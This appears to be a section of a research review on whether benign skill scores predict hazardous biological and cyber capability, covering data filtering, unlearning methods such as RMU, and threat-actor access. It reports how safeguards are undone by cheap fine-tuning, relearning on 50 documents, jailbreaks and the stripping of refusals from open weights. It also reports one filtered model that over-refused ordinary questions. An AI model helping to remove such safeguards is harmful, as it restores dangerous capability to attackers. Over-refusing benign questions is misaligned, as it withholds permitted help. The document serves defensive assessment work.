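Their main result is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in the largest model, against about 30-fold for document filtering. They get this number from the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token, on medical text. Suppose that a filtered model trained with computing C ends up with a medical loss of L. They then use the unfiltered models to work out how much computing, C′, would be enough to reach the same loss:

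slowdown = C / C′

A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text equally well. Training data increased in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. By that estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as one with 330 million.

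The larger figure, 7,000, needs some caution. By the same reasoning, the smallest unfiltered model in the study used only about 870 times less computing than the largest, so the 7,000 seems to come from extending the trend line past the models that Rathi and Radford trained.

The number also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to restore the medical skill. Rathi and Radford tested that separately, by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. By this measure, document filtering, the usual kind, was barely harder to undo than unlearning, a much less encouraging result than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

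The filtered models' scores on two sets of medical exam questions also fell close to chance. On free-text consumer health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. A lenient judge might give some credit to wrong answers that were fluent, such as a reply that listed cancer among the causes of dry lips. Under token filtering, biology scores dipped slightly and scores in other sciences stayed about the same, so a biology test would detect only a little of the loss and a physics test none.

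When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the filter's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text and lowers performance overall.

Filtering also changed how the models responded to refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Combining document filtering with refusal training would therefore lower scores on the benign proxy too, and the assessor would have no undistorted score to infer from.

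### Protein models: benign skill rises while filtered skill lags

The clearest evidence on scale comes from protein language models, which are trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to fill in amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists use these models to predict, among other things, which mutations will damage a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and data filtering is the usual safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

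Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied this question in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), with support from the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on 315 billion tokens each. The forget domain was viral proteins and the retain domain was all other proteins. Their nested filters ranged from one that removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the data) to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

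The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins but not their relatives. The middle column gives the extra error in filling in hidden amino acids. The last column gives the change in how well the model ranks mutations by their effect, measured as a rank correlation with laboratory results.

| Parameters | Extra error on viral proteins | Change in mutation ranking on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
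| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Only the last two changes in mutation ranking are statistically distinguishable from zero. On non-viral proteins, the prediction errors of the filtered and unfiltered models differed by at most 0.008 at every size.

Filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the mutation-ranking score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one, so the filtered model achieved 36% of the unfiltered model's gain (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the scores rose by 0.232 and 0.231 respectively, so the filtered model achieved 99% of the gain (95% interval 96% to 103%). The viral estimate is imprecise, but the two intervals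 are far from overlapping.

An assessor could use non-viral skill as a benign proxy for viral skill. Among the unfiltered models, each point gained on non-viral proteins came with about 0.84 of a point on viral ones. For the filtered models, that ratio predicts a viral gain of about 0.195 from the smallest size to the largest, but the real gain was 0.071, which is 0.124 lower. At 150 million parameters, the proxy would have been off by only about 0.02, so an assessor who checked it there would have found nothing wrong.

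The regression example with five invented models had the same pattern, but its safeguards grew stronger as general skill rose. Here the filter is identical at every size and the models never refuse. The error grows because a larger model learns more from the same data, so it loses more when some of that data is left out.

### How far the protein result reaches

Much of the effect comes from one viral family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. They account for about 77.5% of the extra prediction error in the 3-billion-parameter model. They are also the only family for which the decline in mutation ranking is clearly real (−0.342 across six laboratory data sets). The decline for the family that includes influenza was close to zero (−0.018 across nine data sets).

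Maiwald and colleagues argue that filtering hurt performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models were best at them. Viruses on government biosecurity lists contributed only about 5% of the extra error at 650 million parameters, and influenza A contributed 0.3%. Filtering may do little about the pathogens that worry assessors most, or the models may still have been too weak on those pathogens for filtering to matter. If the second explanation is right, stronger models would show a larger effect.

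The study has other limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, for less than a third as long as the original versions of this model family, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how a change in those scores translates into risk.

One of their results shows that harmless training can recover some of the skill lost to filtering. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory mutation data for non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. Its viral score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On viral data unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also gained from this training and stayed ahead. A benign proxy measured after such training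 may therefore be less far off than one measured before it.

Whether results from stand-in domains carry over to weapons-relevant text is another open question. Medicine, for example, is fairly easy to label because it is broad and has a large, distinctive vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that filtering out toxic text gave no reliable protection, perhaps because a model can produce toxic text without knowing precise facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as a further unknown whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data that a filter has approved. If they can, the gap between benign and hazardous skill might narrow again at larger scales. Rathi and Radford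 also raise the possibility that very capable models might learn enough from the few hazardous samples that a filter misses.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed from the training data. The largest model cost the most to restore. It needed 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, to match its unfiltered version at filling in viral amino acids, and they put the cost at 47 to 79 US dollars. Recovering its mutation-ranking skill took less than half as much computing. The models lost a little non-viral skill, far less than the viral skill they regained.

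Some other attempts to restore filtered abilities took even less training. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 regained such abilities after 50 fine-tuning steps, in under an hour on one H100. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as the forget domain and models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Its largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical text. *DETER* also tested a method that trains the model away from medical text during pretraining. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

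| Study | Filtered model | Fine-tuning | Share of pretraining tokens | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, dual-use biology | 305 million tokens, full recovery not reported | 0.06% | about $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, full recovery | 0.25% to 0.42% | $47 to $79 |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion, medicine | 100,000 tokens, full recovery of the loss | about 0.0005% | not given |
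| Wei and colleagues | 7 billion, virus genomes | 50 steps | not given | under $4 |

The shares in the first three rows are calculated from each study's token counts. The price for *Deep Ignorance* is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for a single run, and the last price applies their rate of 4 dollars per chip-hour. The rows can't be ranked strictly because they use different tests of recovery, such as matching an unfiltered twin's prediction error or answering exam questions. Discussing another study that fine-tuned Evo 2, Maiwald and colleagues also note that we don't know how well Evo 2 would have done without its filter. Researchers can then show that an ability improved, but not whether all of it came back.

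The studies disagree on whether lost capability is harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the disagreement comes from the amount of pretraining data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more of it, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If a developer made a model ten times larger and trained it on ten times as much data, and an attacker then needed five times as many tokens to undo the filter (invented figures), the share would halve, although the attack would take five times the data and perhaps fifty times the computing.

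The protein results are less clear than the headline trend. The computing needed for recovery rose about tenfold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, then three- to sixfold from 650 million to 3 billion. But the number of tokens needed seems to have levelled off. The 650-million-parameter model needed roughly 3,500 to 4,000 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 3,000 and 5,000 steps of the same size. Most of the last increase may therefore only reflect the extra computing a larger model needs to process each token. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computing required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but two data points at the top of the range are weak evidence for it.

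These recovery prices cover only computing and assume that the attacker already has suitable data. That is reasonable for proteins, because most sequences are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data would be the bottleneck for text, and point out that building the WMDP question sets and their associated documents cost over 200,000 dollars. The money paid experts to write and check a research benchmark, so it is an uncertain guide to what an attacker would spend, but high-quality hazardous text is clearly harder to collect than protein sequences. Skill is becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who undid Evo 2's filtering over a weekend with the help of an AI coding agent.

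For an open-weight model, benign skill can be a poor predictor of the released version's hazardous capability but still roughly predict what an attacker could have a few days later. The 3-billion-parameter protein model fell 0.124 short of what its non-viral skill predicted, and fine-tuning removed that shortfall for about the price of a restaurant meal.

### Storing hazardous knowledge in removable parameters

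A related method trains the model on hazardous text but steers the resulting updates into a small, fixed part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run yields two models, one with the hazardous ability for trusted users and one without it. Rathi and Radford add that the approach may tolerate bad labels better than filtering does, because the model can learn to sort text that the labels missed. An evaluator could also test the same model with and without the removable part and measure the difference, without training a separate unfiltered model. How much fine-tuning it would take to teach the reduced model the missing subject is a separate question, as it is for a filtered model.

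### What developers disclose, and what they add

An assessor who knew exactly what a developer had filtered could at least guess whether benign research skill overstated or understated the model's weapons-relevant capability, but developers rarely give enough detail. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how, how much, or whether it worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* noted a year later that reports on new models often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing used to filter it.

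Kyle O'Brien, joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but won't keep working as models improve.

Developers can also increase a model's specialist skill, as OpenAI did by giving GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra training in biology. A proxy based on mathematics or a broad science exam would tend to underestimate what such a model can do in hazardous biology, because the usual relationship between general and hazardous skill comes from models without that training. A proxy based on laboratory biology would reflect the extra skill, but it might overestimate hazardous capability if the added material was mostly far from anything dangerous.

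Suppose a filtered model and a model specialized in biology both score 80 on a general science test, and an ordinary model with that score would get 74 on a hazardous one. The filtered model might get 55 and the specialized model 85 (all figures are invented). If an assessor includes both when fitting a line to predict hazardous scores from general ones, the line will pass somewhere between them and predict neither score well. The assessor could separate the two effects by comparing only models with similar training data, but developers tend not to disclose the information needed to do this.

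## Does unlearning remove hazardous knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning lets a developer train a model on all the data and target the hazardous knowledge afterwards, which costs far less than retraining on filtered data. With both methods, general scores hold up and scores on hazardous topics fall towards guessing. In most published tests of unlearning, however, a little further training brings the hazardous scores almost all the way back, which suggests that the model kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to use it.

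### WMDP as a test

Most of this research relies on one test, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous work or lies close to it, and left out the most sensitive material so that they could publish the rest. WMDP is therefore a proxy too, though a much closer one than a general science exam. WMDP scores normally rise with general skill, so a model that is strong in general but weak on WMDP is unusual.

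Cybersecurity makes up 54% of WMDP's questions and chemistry only 11%, so a single score for all three subjects mostly reflects cybersecurity. An assessor interested in biological or chemical weapons needs the separate scores. Chemistry also has the least evidence on unlearning. The main results in the 2024 paper and in the detailed 2026 comparison described below cover biology and cybersecurity.

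### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the test, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). As a language model reads, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. RMU picks one layer partway through and trains the model to produce meaningless activations there when the text is hazardous, and its usual activations when the text is harmless. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

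loss = average of ‖h(hazardous token) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(harmless token) − h₀(harmless token)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations of the model in training and of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random direction, chosen once at the start, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term, the forget term, is small when hazardous text produces activations close to the target. The second, the retain term, is small when harmless text produces the same activations in both models. The weight α sets how much the retain term counts.

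Suppose each token's activations were just two numbers and the random target were (3, 4). A hazardous token with activations of (3, 1) would add 3² = 9 to the forget term. If a harmless token's activations drifted from (2, 2) to (2, 2.1), the retain term would be 0.01, which a typical α of 1,200 would multiply to 12. Training can therefore move hazardous activations a long way, but even a slight drift on harmless text adds a lot to the loss.

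Neither term of the loss measures whether the model still stores a fact. The loss is low as long as the later layers receive a meaningless signal when the text looks hazardous, even if the weights that store the facts have barely changed.

In 2024, unlearning with RMU cut the biology score of the open-weight model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An assessor using MMLU as the benign proxy would have found a large gap between general and hazardous skill, and might reasonably have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

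Written answers can reveal interference that a multiple-choice score doesn't pick up. When Easley and Farquhar (2025) applied RMU to a 9-billion-parameter Google model in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the model's output on forgotten topics often contained strings of nonsense. A model that was never trained on a subject usually writes fluent mistakes, as the filtered medical models did, so garbled text on one subject and normal text on everything else is a sign of interference.

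### A test that separates removal from hiding

Suppose a developer unlearns 100 facts that are unrelated to one another. To find out whether the knowledge is still in the model, a tester can briefly train it on 50 of them and then ask about the other 50. That training can't have taught the model the other answers, so if it now gives them, they were still in the weights. The same test works with training on entirely unrelated text.

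A useful summary of the result is

share recovered = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

A share near 1 means unlearning hid the knowledge. A share near 0 is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone, or the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind to recover it.

Two papers from 2024 showed that unlearned models usually regain the answers after further training. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered 88% of the original accuracy on facts that the further training had left out. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous ability of models treated with RMU by training them on ten unrelated examples. Researchers have since found that the knowledge can also return after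 a single step of further training, or when someone compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a score for the released version may not hold for the copies in use.

### Relearning results in 2026

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve unlearning methods to four open-weight models. They then tried to reverse eleven of the methods on every model, each time by training for five passes over 50 documents. The table shows the results for RMU, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The last column applies the formula above to their scores.

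| Model | Original score | After RMU | After relearning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.9% | 32.6% | 50.7% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | 54.6% | 26.5% | 54.2% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.8% | 71.9% | 72.0% | nothing to recover |

On Zephyr, the model from the 2024 paper, accuracy rose by 27.78 percentage points, the largest recovery RMU showed on any of the four models. This training amounts to roughly 60 steps, whereas *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous papers.

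These figures don't come from the strict form of the test, because the 50 documents came from the hazardous text the developer wanted the model to forget. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning, but probably not much, since 50 documents can hardly contain the answers to more than 3,000 questions. The scores also returned to their original level and stopped there, as one would expect if the training had uncovered old knowledge. The 2024 papers got similar results with material that couldn't have taught the answers.

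The experiment may also make recovery look a little too easy. Ataee and Triantafillou stored most methods' changes in small add-on sets of weights attached to the original network, and the relearning trained add-ons of the same size in the same places. Changes made directly to the original weights might be harder to reverse. But the experiment could also understate recovery, because they tried only one modest amount of training and expect that more would recover more.

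RMU failed differently on Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models, where it didn't lower the WMDP scores at all. By the paper's accuracy figures, neither did nine of the other eleven methods. The paper lists only one group of settings for each method, so better-chosen settings might well have worked. But a developer could report having run an unlearning method on a large model when the method had changed almost nothing.

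### Four outcomes of unlearning

These scores reflect several quite different outcomes, which Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish using three matched sets of text and questions. The hazardous set covers the WMDP subjects. The second covers harmless related subjects, with MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security, and the third covers everything else.

For each set of text, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error is to a small change in each of its weights, and how much those sensitivities shifted after unlearning:

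shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

where F is the list of sensitivities before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards. They assign each treated model to a class by these rules, applied in order:

- *No-op*: the shift is below 1.5% on every set of text.
- *Globally destructive*: the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters as large as the bigger of the other two shifts.
- *Partially localised*: the shift is larger on hazardous text than on neighbouring text.
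- *Collateral dominant*: the shift on neighbouring text is at least as large as the one on hazardous text.

The next table shows one method from each class applied to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on the other subjects before unlearning. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU that sets the size of the random target differently, and RSV is a similar method. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict hazardous text badly.

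| Method and class | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | Other subjects | WMDP biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV (no-op) | 70.5% | 54.2% | 77.8% | 65.7% | 70.5% |
| RMU (partially localised) | 32.9% | 48.8% | 74.3% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive-RMU (collateral dominant) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Gradient ascent (globally destructive) | 24.7% | 28.3% | 27.8% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

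Each classification applies to one unlearning method on one model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localised on the two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

The class also doesn't show how much knowledge a model has lost. Across the twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the internal measure of how well each method had spared neighbouring subjects barely correlated with the test scores (−0.13). The internal measure was better at predicting relearning. Among the eleven treated models put through relearning, those with a larger shift on hazardous text tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). With so few models this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that methods like RMU disturb how a model handles hazardous text and leave the knowledge in place.

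In the last column, only gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B kept the hazardous score at the level of guessing, but the model's scores on everything else also stayed at that level. A relearning test therefore needs to measure general knowledge too, or a ruined model will be mistaken for a safe one.

The same method on Zephyr could mislead a tester in the opposite way, by suggesting that hidden hazardous knowledge had returned. Gradient ascent had reduced that model to guessing as well, and relearning raised its average WMDP accuracy by 0.1652. But accuracy on the general subjects also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, and Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the training partly repaired a collapsed model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. Fifty documents on biology and cybersecurity can't have taught the model law or history, though, so most of its general knowledge must also have survived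 in the weights, and a collapsed model may retain more knowledge than its scores suggest.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

RMU's retain term protects only the knowledge its harmless text covers, and virology overlaps a lot with the hazardous text. Unlearning is therefore likely to do some damage to neighbouring subjects, and the measured amount depends heavily on the method and on how careful the measurement is.

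Ataee and Triantafillou report that RMU cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by a relative 27.9% in the subjects next to WMDP, compared with 48.4% on WMDP itself. They based the first figure on random samples of 40 questions, which are small enough to give quite misleading results. In the sample, the combined score for virology and college biology fell by 17.5 points. On the full sets of 310 questions, RMU scored only about 4 points below the three no-op methods, used here as a stand-in for the original model, and a gap of that size is close to what chance alone could produce.

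The harm to computer security was much clearer: the score on the full set of 100 questions was 58%, against about 80% for the no-op methods. Adaptive-RMU did far more damage, as the table shows for virology, and cut the computer security score to 32%. College biology scores fell least under both methods, probably because much of the subject has little to do with the forget domain.

On Zephyr, RMU lowered the overall MMLU score from 60.2% to 51.1%, much more than the one-point drop in the original paper. The two studies applied RMU differently, so how much benign capability a method removes depends on how the developer applies it as well as on the loss function.

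Unlearning can also reduce performance in subjects that seem unrelated. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, applied RMU to three models until their WMDP scores were around 30%, then looked for side effects in other MMLU subjects. They trained a small network to compare the activations of the original and treated models on ordinary text, and had a language model describe the features that had changed. The affected subjects could be identified from these descriptions with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing. An assessor could use such a method to avoid choosing a damaged subject as the benign proxy, but would need the original model's weights, which outsiders seldom have.

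### How the damage masks the gap

When unlearning also damages benign skills, it lowers the benign proxy score along with the hazardous one. An assessor who judges a model by the gap between the two scores will then underestimate how much unlearning lowered the hazardous score and, if the damage is severe enough, will see no gap.

Adaptive-RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP biology score by about 43 points, and the model's virology score is about 22 points lower than those of the no-op models. Suppose an assessor uses virology as the proxy and expects the hazardous-domain score to fall by 0.8 points for each point lost in virology, the slope from the five invented models earlier. The drop in virology would then account for 17.6 of the 43 points. About two-fifths of the loss would look like ordinary weakness in biology, and about 25 points would remain unexplained.

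College biology scores fell by about 7 points, so with that subject as the proxy, the line accounts for fewer than 6 of the 43 points, and the gap is obvious. This reverses the usual advice to choose a proxy close to the hazardous domain. A close proxy normally predicts better, but unlearning is also most likely to damage it. Using two proxies at different distances is safer than using either alone, because a model that does well in college biology but scores close to chance in virology has an unusual profile worth investigating.

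Gradient ascent is the extreme case, with every score near 25%. The benign proxy predicts a very weak model, which matches the hazardous score. Both accurately reflect deployed performance, but on Zephyr they would have been a poor guide to what the model could do after a little more training.

Relearning also restores the neighbouring subjects. In the 40-question sample, Adaptive-RMU's combined score for virology and college biology rose from 47.5% to 77.5%, the original level, after training on the 50 documents. An assessor who tested only the unlearned model would therefore underestimate both its benign and its hazardous skill, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

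### How low can a WMDP score go?

A model can lose all its hazardous knowledge and still score above 25%, the score for guessing, which researchers often treat as the mark of complete removal, because some test questions cover harmless material. Easley and Farquhar checked a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 did not test hazardous knowledge. One asked which command changes the permissions on a file, which computing students commonly learn.

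A model that had lost all its hazardous knowledge and kept all its harmless knowledge would still get many of those 20 right, so its score would be

floor = (108 × 0.25 + 20 × h) / 128

where h is its accuracy on the harmless questions. Before unlearning, the model in the study scored 58% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the harmless questions, the floor is about 30%. Those questions tend to be the easier ones, however, and if the model got them all right, the floor is about 37%.

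The choice of floor changes the verdict. The unlearning method that Easley and Farquhar propose trains the model to represent a hazardous request internally as if it were an ordinary one, and it brought the score down from 58% to 37%. The share of skill kept, calculated as for Chen and colleagues' filter, is then

| Floor | Share of hazardous skill kept |
|---|---|
| 25% | 12 / 33 = 36% |
| 30% | 7 / 28 = 25% |
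| 37% | 0 / 21 = 0% |

The same score could mean that the model kept a third of its measurable hazardous skill or none of it. Easley and Farquhar say that the model may still contain the knowledge but be unable to express it, and that their method doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

A score below the floor is also a warning sign. Llama-3.1-8B initially scored 44.2% on the cybersecurity questions, which gives a floor of about 28% if we assume the same share of harmless questions and the same accuracy on them. RMU lowered the score to 25.9%. That is only slightly below the floor, and a sample of 128 questions is a rough guide to the other 1,859, but the result is consistent with the loss of more than 20 points in computer security. Ranking unlearning methods by how close they get to 25% may reward the method that destroys the most ordinary knowledge.

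The sample covered only cybersecurity, so the share of harmless questions in the biology and chemistry parts could be higher or lower. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, which is a separate reason to expect a model without the knowledge to score above chance there.

### Do developers use unlearning?

No developer appears to have said publicly that a deployed frontier model relies on unlearning. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their latest models are mainly refusal training and provider filters. Most evidence for unlearning comes from open-weight models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer, and it is mixed for the larger ones. In the 2024 paper, RMU sharply lowered the WMDP scores of a model with 34 billion parameters, but in 2026 it left those of the similarly sized Qwen3-32B unchanged. It is unclear how well unlearning would work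 on a leading commercial system.

Developers' silence about unlearning is weak evidence that none of them use it. Multiple-choice scores can't settle the question either, because data filtering can produce the same pattern. An outside assessor can run the relearning test on an open-weight model, and the test is inexpensive enough that there is little excuse for omitting it. If a model is available only through a company's service, the developer would have to run the test and publish the amount of training used, the general score alongside the hazardous one, and the scores from before unlearning.

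## Does benign skill overstate or understate the risk, and from whom?

A benign proxy gives a single estimate of a model's hazardous skill, but how much help people get from the model depends on their access to it. After unlearning, a model may be useless for hazardous work to a customer on a website and almost as capable as before to someone who downloads the weights and trains them on 50 documents. The same estimate can be far too high for the customer and about right for the downloader, so an assessor has to specify the user before judging whether the proxy overstates or understates the risk.

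Developers' risk thresholds only partly specify the user. The wording compared in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers what the user already knows, such as a basic technical background, but not whether the user has access to the public service, a jailbreak or the model's weights.

Zhang (2026), in the Tsinghua University thesis *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang lists six attributes to describe: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. When benign skill is used as a proxy for weapons-relevant capability, technical sophistication and money probably matter most, because they determine which safeguards the attacker can undo. Prior knowledge determines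 how much of the model's answer the attacker can use.

### Three users and three safeguards

The table covers an ordinary customer of a company's service, a customer who gets past refusals, and someone who has the model's weights and suitable data for further training. "Too high" means the proxy predicts more hazardous skill than that user can get from the model. Each cell assumes that the model has only that safeguard, that the safeguard works without lowering the proxy score, and that the prediction comes from models without safeguards.

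| User | Refusals, including provider filters | Data filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Too high: the service withholds what the model knows | Too high, unless the user supplies the missing text: the model lacks the facts but can still read | Too high: the model can't use what it may still store |
| Customer who gets past refusals | About right or a little too high: the knowledge is intact, but a jailbreak can make answers less accurate | Too high: the model has no hidden knowledge for a jailbreak to reach | Probably too high: most known recoveries took further training, not clever prompts |
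| Holder of the weights with suitable data | About right or too low: removing refusals is cheap, and specialist training can add skill | Too high at first, then about right: the result depends on the data and computing spent | About right or too low: brief training restores most of the knowledge, and more can add skill |

Some safeguards fail, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites an attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data that had no useful effect. For a model like that, benign skill would be a roughly accurate proxy for the weapons-relevant capability available to anyone who got past the refusals, whatever the developer reported about filtering.

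A safeguard that also lowers the benign score moves every cell towards "too low". In the earlier example, refusals of harmless questions lowered the predicted hazardous score from 74 to 58, so someone who got past the refusals would get 16 points more than predicted.

The users in the table can also help one another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four types of actor, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's. They point out that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the altered version for anyone to download, so ordinary users don't need to modify it themselves. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.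 The top row of the table may therefore stop describing ordinary users of an open-weight model well soon after its release.

Some companies let customers fine-tune even closed models, which Tse and colleagues note can override the models' refusals.

### One model and three errors

For the invented model with a general skill of 80, the line for models without safeguards (10 plus 0.8 times general skill) predicts a hazardous score of 74. Suppose testers then measure what each user could get from it.

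| User | Hazardous score | Error of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 49 | 25 too high |
| Customer who gets past refusals | 72 | 2 too high |
| Holder of the weights, after specialist fine-tuning | 78 | 4 too low |

Refusals account for 23 of the 25 points in the first row (72 minus 49). The other two could come from a small gap in the model's knowledge, damage done while removing the refusals, or chance. On a 200-question test, a score of 72% has a standard error of about three points, so neither the 2-point error nor the 4-point one would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

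A small error can still change a decision. If a regulator restricts models that score 75 or more, the proxy's score of 74 would leave this one unrestricted, although someone with the weights could reach 78. The 25-point error would matter if the threshold were 60. The regulator would then restrict the model, although an ordinary customer gets only 49 from it. That might still be the right decision, because a customer with a working jailbreak gets 72.

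Averaging the three errors would make the proxy look about 8 points too high, which isn't true for any of the users.

### Shortfalls that safeguards did not cause

When a model scores lower on hazardous tasks than its benign skill predicts, its safeguards may explain only part of the shortfall. An assessor who attributes all of it to them may overestimate how much the score would rise if someone removed them.

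Developers train models on different mixtures of material, so two models with the same general skill can have different strengths. Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve other open models. On SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology, Beam came eighth with 48.5%, almost 11 points behind Kimi K3. On the test of practical work with human pathogens, it came first with 61%, a point ahead of Kimi K3. An assessor who used the routine test as a proxy for the pathogen test would have ranked Beam too low. Refusals probably don't explain the difference, because Beam refused more sensitive biology prompts than Kimi K3 did, which would if anything have lowered its pathogen score.

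On WMDP's chemistry questions, Beam was again well behind (62.4%, against 77% for Kimi K3), so the same proxy can rank a model too low for biology and about right for chemistry. The pathogen test has only 100 questions and the top five models scored within a point of one another, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

Laboratory work also requires hands-on knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, which people mostly learn through practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether a model's knowledge helps beginners with such work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus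 and measuring an RNA sample. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no protocols. The main outcome was whether they completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

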